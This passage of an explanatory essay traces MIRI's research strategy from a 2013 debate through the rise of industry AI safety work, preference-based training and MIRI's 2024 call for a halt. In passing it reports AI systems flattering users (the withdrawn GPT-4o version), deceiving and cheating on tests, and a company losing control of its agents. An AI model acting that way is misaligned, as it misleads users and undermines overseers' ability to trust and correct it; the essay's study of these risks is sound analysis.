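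### The conversation of October 2013

On 27 October 2013, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser met Karnofsky and two scientists from Stanford to discuss whether MIRI was doing the right thing. The scientists were Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science, and Dario Amodei, a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics who would later run the AI company Anthropic. MIRI (2014) published a 62-page edited transcript.

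Yudkowsky said that civilisation was not dealing with the problem and that he did not expect this to change, so MIRI should "just go do it". He had little hope that handing a set of results to a careless AI project thirty years later would help, because its builders would have needed to think about safety from the start.

Muehlhauser also thought that nobody else would make technical progress, but he had other reasons too. He expected that people would learn some strategic facts, such as how easily a nearly Friendly AI might turn out worse than an indifferent one, only by trying to solve the technical problems. He thought that mathematics attracted the cleverest people more easily than strategy did, and he hoped that some of them would then think about strategy too. Wei Dai had asked him what strategic information the workshops had produced so far, and he had answered "Very little", because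 they had only just begun.

Steinhardt doubted that AI needed formal proofs of safety. He preferred statistical guarantees, which come from testing a system many times. Yudkowsky accepted such guarantees as long as the next case was of the same kind as the earlier ones. For example, if a system has passed 1,000 independent tests and nothing else is known about it, a standard formula puts the chance that it fails the next one at

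1 ÷ (1,000 + 2) ≈ 0.1%.

But the formula holds only if the next test resembles the earlier ones. A system that has become far more intelligent than its makers has options it never had during testing, so Yudkowsky did not think testing could give even 90% confidence in a superintelligence. Steinhardt thought a system would not become that capable without learning to cope with changing conditions. Amodei suspected that many potentially dangerous AIs would fail for ordinary reasons before they could do much harm.

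MIRI (2014) also published a summary of the disagreements that all the participants had approved. Several of them look different now:

| Question | Critics' view in 2013 | Yudkowsky's view in 2013 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a general question-answering AI feasible? | Relatively plausible (Steinhardt, Amodei) | Really hard | Such systems are in everyday use |
| Can people examine its internal state? | Not too hard (Steinhardt, Amodei) | Often opaque at first, and only partly transparent later | Researchers can explain only part of it |
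| Will academics work on problems described in plain English? | Yes (Steinhardt, Amodei) | Not usually, so MIRI must first do 50–80% of the work | Many have |
| Is it easy to rally people behind safety? | Relatively easy (Karnofsky, Amodei) | No | Far more people work on it, but the companies still compete to build more powerful systems |
| Will better AI tools help to solve the hardest problems later? | Yes (Karnofsky) | There may be too little time, and useful tools may not be safe | AI companies are relying on it, without proof that it will work |

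Yudkowsky was most clearly wrong about how many people would join him. When Steinhardt said he knew of no one working on the problem of how to specify an AI's goals indirectly, Yudkowsky predicted that this would still be true in 30 years. Within four years, researchers at the leading AI companies had made the problem a major subject.

### Why technical work won

Nobody in these discussions explained why MIRI was not working on enhancement or emulation instead, so any explanation must combine what people said elsewhere with some inference.

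Yudkowsky had said in 2006 that he expected AI to arrive before powerful enhancement, which largely explains his own choice but not MIRI's decision in 2013. MIRI listed "AI timelines agnosticism" among the assumptions behind its strategic research, so it was not relying on a forecast that AI was close. Expecting AI first also favours Friendly AI research only if that research has a fair chance of finishing in time, and several people close to the institute doubted that it did.

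Salamon and Wei Dai both argued that emulated or enhanced humans would eventually build a superintelligence, so somebody would have to make AI safe whichever route came first. But it did not follow that present-day humans had to do it. People who wanted smarter humans first accepted that the problem was unavoidable, which is why they wanted better researchers to solve it.

The best argument for starting at once was that the research might need many steps in sequence, which adding people later could not speed up. Yudkowsky had used a version of it since 2006. In the 2013 conversation he warned that too little time might remain once good tools existed. *Why We Need Friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom, 2013) responded to the objection that it was too early to start by saying that economic incentives favour speed over safety. Those incentives are a good reason to expect too little safety research,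 but not to think that the research must take decades. The paper also recommended technical research alongside strategy and raising awareness, without putting it first.

Other people were already paying for neuroscience and genetics. The European Union chose to fund the Human Brain Project in January 2013, and in early April, less than two weeks before MIRI announced its new strategy, President Obama proposed spending about $100 million on brain research in the next year alone. With half a million dollars a year, MIRI could hardly have affected the pace of either field. MIRI did not give this reason in its published plans, but it used the same reasoning when it left outreach to Oxford and Cambridge. The argument is strong for laboratory work but weak for theory, since a study of how to select volunteers for emulation would have cost no more than a study of decision theory.

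The institute did raise the fear that brain research would lead to dangerous AI, both in Muehlhauser's list and in the report on the 2011 workshop. But Muehlhauser had conceded that research on safe designs carried a similar danger. The fear is therefore a reason to prefer Friendly AI research only if that research adds much more to safety than emulation would, which was disputed.

Enhancement might also have damaged the institute's reputation. The institute wanted academic respectability, and discussions of genetic selection attracted people interested in race. One reader of *So You Want to Save the World* responded by comparing the intelligence of ethnic groups. But nobody at the institute is on record as avoiding enhancement for this reason. MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014) lists Shulman and Bostrom's paper on embryo selection among the year's work, and Muehlhauser wrote publicly about amplification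 in the same year. An embarrassed organisation would probably have done neither, although publishing a paper is much less controversial than funding a breeding programme.

The institute's history probably mattered most. Its founder was known for his work on Friendly AI, and people usually joined or donated because his arguments had convinced them. Peter Thiel gave $250,000 of the $500,000–700,000 that the institute raised in the year before its February 2011 conversation with GiveWell. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, spent several days in the San Francisco area looking for someone who could refute the institute's ideas, and became a donor when he found nobody. There is no evidence that either man told the institute what to study. But because its supporters had mostly chosen it for Friendly AI, the institute had little reason to reconsider each year whether to pursue something else.

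Yudkowsky's reputation also gave MIRI a respectable reason to continue, since it could say it had a comparative advantage in Friendly AI. This was true, and it was compatible with many insiders' hopes for emulation. Someone could think emulation would be safer and still work on Friendly AI because a few mathematicians might make a difference there.

### From one institute to the AI companies

MIRI decided to continue in the same direction, leaving most outreach and strategic research to others (MIRI 2014). The timing was good. In 2012 a deep neural network had won the ImageNet image-recognition competition with an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the best competing method, and companies were beginning to invest heavily in the technique. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014 and persuaded many influential people that AI might become dangerous. The book also covered emulation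 and enhancement, but its readers focused mostly on the problem of controlling AI.

Money followed quickly. In January 2015 the entrepreneur Elon Musk promised $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit, for research on keeping AI safe. It soon funded 37 projects, many of them at universities. OpenAI started that December with safety as part of its stated purpose. Karnofsky changed his mind about the importance of the field, and Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation he led, became one of its largest funders. It gave OpenAI $30 million over three years in 2017, and MIRI $3.75 million over the same length of time. By then, as *MIRI Update and Fundraising Case* noted, several effective altruist organisations considered AI an important cause. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the ways of doing the most good.)

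AI companies could hire people to do technical safety work, an advantage over the other routes that nobody had emphasised in 2011. Much of the work made their products more useful, and it let them present themselves as responsible without having to stop developing AI. No comparable industry needed brain emulations or more intelligent children. This is an inference, but it explains why technical work grew so much faster than enhancement or emulation, even among people who shared Wei Dai's worries.

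In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argued that a fairly close-knit community had formed around ideas from effective altruism and the study of existential risk. They described how web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions reinforced one another, and how members then moved into companies, universities and government. Their account helps explain why the field of AI safety grew and why its members often shared assumptions that outsiders did not, though it does not show that those assumptions were false.

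Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres made a harsher criticism in *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024). They traced both the pursuit of general AI and the fear of it to transhumanism and related movements, which they linked to twentieth-century eugenics, and argued that these ideas distract from the harm AI already does. The link to transhumanism is real, and some participants in the LessWrong debate did want to breed more intelligent people. But we can't tell whether a superintelligence would be dangerous from where the idea came from. Gebru and Torres wanted developers to build systems with limited, well-defined purposes instead of general ones. MIRI now wants something similar, for different reasons.

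### What technical safety became

The work that spread was closer to what MIRI's critics had wanted than to MIRI's own mathematics. Steinhardt told Muehlhauser in January 2014 that he would introduce the subject by pointing to the harm that badly engineered systems can do as people rely on them more, according to notes published by MIRI (2014). Muehlhauser had once drafted a paper that took this approach, but some people were not excited by it. Two years later Amodei, Steinhardt, Paul Christiano and three others published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which took almost exactly the same approach. One of its examples was a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because nobody had told it not to. Christiano had earlier helped produce MIRI's probability result.

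MIRI was meanwhile promoting a more theoretical programme. Its *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* called a system "aligned with human interests" if it was smarter than humans and reliably pursued beneficial goals. The agenda required a solid formal understanding of why people could trust such a system, beyond a design that seemed to work. The word "aligned" became much more widely used than MIRI's mathematics. In 2017 a reviewer at Open Philanthropy gave MIRI's approach only about a 25% chance of being applicable, and thought research on learning from humans looked more promising.

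That research became the basis of modern AI training. In 2017 Christiano, Amodei, Legg and others published a method that lets people train an AI by comparing examples of its behaviour. A person sees two examples, *A* and *B*, and chooses the better one. The researchers then train a second model to give each example a score *r*, so that the chance of a person preferring *A* is

P(*A* preferred to *B*) = *e*<sup>*r*(*A*)</sup> ÷ (*e*<sup>*r*(*A*)</sup> + *e*<sup>*r*(*B*)</sup>).

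If *A* scores one point more than *B*, people should prefer *A* about 73% of the time. The AI then practises until its behaviour earns high scores. The researchers used about 900 comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which would have been very hard to specify in a program. Companies later used the same basic method to turn language models into helpful assistants.

Nobody has to write down what humans value, but the AI learns to do what people approve of, which may not be what is good for them. Yudkowsky had warned in the 2013 conversation that an AI that learned to predict human approval would also learn all the ways to fool people into approving. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of its GPT-4o model after a few days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. This was the kind of mistake Yudkowsky had described, but it was also visible and easy to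 reverse, as his critics would have expected. The episode does not show whether people could correct a much more capable system the same way.

Other researchers now test models for dangerous abilities, try to interpret the calculations inside neural networks, or design ways to supervise an AI that might be trying to deceive them. Almost all of this work involves experiments on existing systems, whereas MIRI in 2013 wanted to understand an ideal reasoner before anyone built a powerful one. Today's researchers have much better evidence about real AI, but nothing close to the proof that MIRI thought a superintelligence would require.

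### MIRI's change of course

MIRI's own research programme did not produce the results it needed. It published some admired theory, including a 2016 method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. But in 2020 it announced that the research it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. Meanwhile, AI companies were making rapid progress with neural networks, which MIRI's mathematics did not describe.

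In its January 2024 *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI made it a priority to persuade governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It would continue some technical research, but had become more pessimistic about finishing in time. According to a footnote, Soares and Yudkowsky did not think humanity should attempt alignment at its present level of ability. They wanted people to enhance human intelligence first, for example by uploading, and leave alignment to the resulting smarter humans.

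Wei Dai had recommended nearly the same thing in 2011, including the delay in AI development, and Yudkowsky had already moved in this direction by 2023. One reader of the update asked whether MIRI should divide its effort differently between halting AI and speeding up enhancement. The two depend on each other, because enhancement is useful only if the halt lasts long enough, and without a plan for ending the halt, it would have to last forever.

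Yudkowsky and Soares made the case to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argued that companies grow AI systems by training them and do not understand the result, so they cannot reliably give a superintelligence the goals they want. They said the first failure could kill everyone, leaving no chance to learn from it. They called for an international ban on developing superintelligence, with strict limits on large collections of AI chips, and supported enhancing human intelligence as a way people might eventually solve the problem.

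In 2013 Wei Dai worried that MIRI would attract people to technically interesting problems and that they would go on to make AI more powerful. If MIRI later decided the work was doing harm, he asked, "how do you get everyone to stop?" By 2024 the people MIRI needed to persuade included the leaders of large companies, some of whom had entered the field because they shared its fears.

### The case for continuing technical work

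Most people in AI safety have not followed MIRI. Many of them would welcome a slower pace, but they doubt that governments will agree to a long halt and enforce it. Let *h* be the chance of a lasting halt, *g* the chance of a good outcome after one, and *t* the chance of a good outcome without one. The overall chance is

*hg* + (1 − *h*)*t*.

Raising *h* by one percentage point adds *g* − *t* points to the total, and raising *t* by one point adds 1 − *h* points. Suppose, as an invented example, that *h* is 10%, *g* is 60% and *t* is 5%. Another point of *h* then adds 0.55 points, and another point of *t* adds 0.9. Technical work is better in this case if it raises *t* as easily as campaigning raises *h*. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that no realistic amount of research can raise *t* appreciably, so a campaign with only a small chance of success is still better. People who think *t* is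 already 50% have even less reason to concentrate on a halt, because each additional point of *h* adds only 0.1.

Supporters of technical work therefore have to show that it can raise *t*. Christiano, who left MIRI's style of research for experiments on machine learning, argued in 2022 that people can learn a lot about alignment from systems too weak to take over the world. He also expected AI to speed up alignment research before it became that dangerous, much as Karnofsky had suggested in 2013. Technical research could help even if governments agreed to a halt, because they would need reliable tests for dangerous systems and ways to detect violations.

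Experience since then supports part of this argument. Researchers have found flattery, deception and cheating on tests in existing models, and have learned to reduce some of these behaviors. AI systems now write much of the code for experiments on other AI systems. But the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face showed that a leading company could still lose control of its agents during a test. Methods that correct weak systems also may not work on much stronger ones.

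If AI does the research, people must also be able to check it. They cannot safely test a method for aligning a superintelligence by building one, the way they can test an ordinary program by running it. Supporters hope to break the work into pieces that people can judge, and to have some AI systems look for mistakes in other systems' work. Yudkowsky and Soares do not believe that people with today's abilities could reliably tell a correct solution from a convincing mistake. This is largely why they want smarter people to work on alignment.
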